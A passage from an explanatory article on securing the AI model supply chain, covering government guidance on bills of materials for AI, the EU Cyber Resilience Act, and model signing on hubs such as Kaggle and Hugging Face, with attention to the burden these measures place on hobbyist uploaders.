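Governments have so far concentrated on bills of materials. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), but it could help companies comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, which will be binding. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026)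 that it expects the recommended contents to change as the technology does.

According to the G7 document, a bill of materials alone is not enough to secure the supply chain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the document recommends connecting the bills to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. This works well for known software bugs, which have entries in a public database, but a scanner can't look up a backdoor in an adapter if nobody has discovered it.

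In July, agencies from more than a dozen countries published CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces American guidance from 2021. It covers all software, including AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* says organisations should produce SBOMs and ask their suppliers for them. If large customers ask, their requests could influence model publishers more than the guidance itself does.

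The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and makes bills of materials compulsory for many products. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), companies have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The law targets products that companies sell in the EU, so the company in the database example might have to account for the adapter, while the hobbyist who shared it for free probably would not.

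### The cost to small uploaders

Any of these methods could make it harder for unknown people to share their work. The tools can confuse even professionals. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub discussions about SLSA that found the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication. Signing through Sigstore also puts the signer's identity, often an email address, in a permanent public log, which someone who shares roleplay adapters under a pseudonym may not want.

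A model hub can handle signing and verification for its users. In a trial on Kaggle, uploaders used the same tools as before, and the site automatically signed each model in the name of the uploader's account. It also checked the signatures and displayed the result. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) concludes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor.

Automatic signing is free for the uploader and protects the file from later tampering, but it doesn't prove who uploaded it. The signature confirms the account name, which visitors could already see on the page. An impostor could still choose a convincing name, and a thief who logged in with a stolen password would also get a valid signature.

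*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) offers some evidence about which policies work. It compared registries, including Hugging Face, and found that more people sign when a registry requires it and that good tools lead to fewer faulty signatures. A hub that made signing automatic could therefore require signatures without driving away many small uploaders.

Hobbyists can also provide stronger proof without much effort. A large laboratory can't easily let outsiders repeat a training run that took hundreds of thousands of processor hours. The uploader of the database adapter can publish the dataset, script and random seed, and the company can repeat the whole run in an afternoon. Unless the data is confidential, a hobbyist can give better evidence of how they made a small adapter than most large companies give for the base model it modifies.
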